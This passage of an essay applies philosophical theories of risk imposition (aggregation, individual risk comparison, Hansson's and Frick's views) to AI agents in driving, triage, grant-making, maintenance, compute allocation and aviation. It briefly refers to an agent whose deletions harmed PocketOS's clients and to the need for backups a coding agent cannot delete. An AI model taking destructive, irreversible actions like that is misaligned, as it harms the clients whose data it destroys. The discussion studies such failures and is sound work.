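Philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable to impose a risk on someone who has not agreed to it. On the aggregating view, the right policy is the one with the greatest expected benefits minus harms, added up across everyone. Government cost-benefit analysis works roughly this way. The economist John Harsanyi defended the view by imagining people who don't know which member of society they will be. He argued that if they thought each position equally likely, they would choose the policy with the highest average welfare.

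Critics object that actual people know who they are, and that one person's benefit does not make up for another person's loss. Thoma describes a related worry about AI agents. If harm to one of two people is unavoidable, a system that only adds up expected harm rates choosing the victim and tossing a coin to decide as equally good, although the coin seems fairer.

In another of Thoma's cases, a driverless car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. The aggregating view favors changing lanes, because that causes 0.002 deaths on average instead of 0.003. A view that compares the risks to each individual also favors changing lanes, because 0.3% is the largest risk that anyone faces. If the other car held four people, changing lanes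 would cause 0.004 deaths on average, so the aggregating view would favor staying in the lane. The view that compares individual risks would still favor changing lanes, because each passenger would face only a 0.1% risk.

John Oberdiek goes further in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012). He argues that imposing a risk matters morally even when no harm follows, because it takes safe options away from people and so reduces their control over their own lives. On this account, the workers on Route 101 lost the option of working in a place closed to traffic, even though no car touched them. Others, including the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, deny that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. If no car was ever going to hit a worker who never noticed the danger, it is hard to say how the risk made that worker's life worse.

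A bigger difficulty is that every policy imposes some risk. Keeping robotaxis off the road means people share it with human drivers instead, and a clinic that sends every patient to the emergency room makes the sickest wait longer. Robert Nozick raised the problem for theories of rights in 1974. It is unclear whether a one-in-a-billion chance of harm violates a person's right not to be harmed, and if it does, nobody may drive a car or light a stove.

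Sven Ove Hansson offers a compromise in which everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but others may override it when the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, impose risks on one another, and nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. Johann Frick has defended a similar idea, that a policy should be justifiable to each person given that person's prospects beforehand.

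Awkwardly, this approach can make a risk unjustifiable just because someone can identify its victims beforehand. Suppose a vaccine saves a thousand children in a million and kills ten. It improves every child's prospects, so a doctor can justify it to every parent. If a test could identify the ten children beforehand, nobody could justify vaccinating them, although the same number die without the test. Frick's supporters can answer that what people owe each other depends on what they can know, and that once a test exists a doctor should use it. By that reasoning, the developer of an AI agent must look for groups who do worse than average, such as the patients who write in a second language.

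### Work that passes the test

These arguments suggest a test, for any kind of work, of whether to judge an agent by its total results instead of by each result. The test is whether judging by the total would give each person who might be hurt better prospects, before anyone knows who will be hurt. It applies only to acts that the agent had permission to take.

PocketOS's clients fail the test, because a delay before deletions would have protected them with almost no downside. Patients who use a triage agent pass only if its error rates are acceptable in each group. Pedestrians in Phoenix probably pass, but on present evidence freeway construction workers do not.

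The standard suits several kinds of work outside finance well. A foundation that gives 20 research grants of $500,000, each with a one-in-ten chance of producing a useful treatment, should expect 18 of them to fail. If it fired its program officers for each failure, they would fund only safe, minor projects, just as trustees once bought only bonds. Correlation matters here as much as in a portfolio. If the grants are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is about 12%. If they all rest on the same theory and succeed or fail together, it is 90%. An AI agent choosing the grants should therefore have to state in advance which assumptions they share. Good results across all the grants can't excuse injuring a volunteer in a clinical trial, so each trial still needs its own ethical approval.

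Maintenance budgets work the same way. Suppose a factory has 200 pumps, and a $500 inspection cuts a pump's chance of breaking down in a year from 10% to 2%. For 180 of the pumps, a breakdown costs $2,000, so an inspection saves $160 on average and isn't worth its price. For the other 20, a breakdown stops production and costs $100,000, so an inspection saves $8,000 on average. If an AI agent inspects only those 20, about 18 of the others will break down each year, and the owner should be satisfied with that result. The answer changes if one of the 180 pumps keeps a neighbor's basement dry, because the neighbor gets none of the money saved by skipping its inspection.

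Computing time may be the closest match to money. When an agent divides a laboratory's computing hours among forty experiments, a failed experiment usually uses up only its own hours, and the laboratory gets more the next month. If several teams share the machines, the agent also has to treat them impartially, since one team's breakthrough doesn't help another team that had too few hours because of it.

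Aviation is a more surprising case because its losses are deaths. Under American and European practice, engineers must show that each type of failure that could destroy an airliner has at most roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from a total allowance for accidents caused by aircraft systems. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators took that rate as the total allowance, assumed about a hundred types of catastrophic failure, and gave each a hundredth of it.

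Judging the total risk works here, even though a fatal crash can't be undone, because the designers trade one chance of death against another for the same passengers. Everyone on board faces the sum of the risks and has no reason to care which system each risk comes from. The designers can therefore spend their effort wherever it reduces the sum the most.

The arithmetic holds only if failures are independent. If two backup sensors each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both fail together once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of failures come from a cause that disables both, such as ice, they fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Regulators therefore don't rely on the budget alone, and also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The equivalent for a coding agent is a backup that the agent cannot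 delete.
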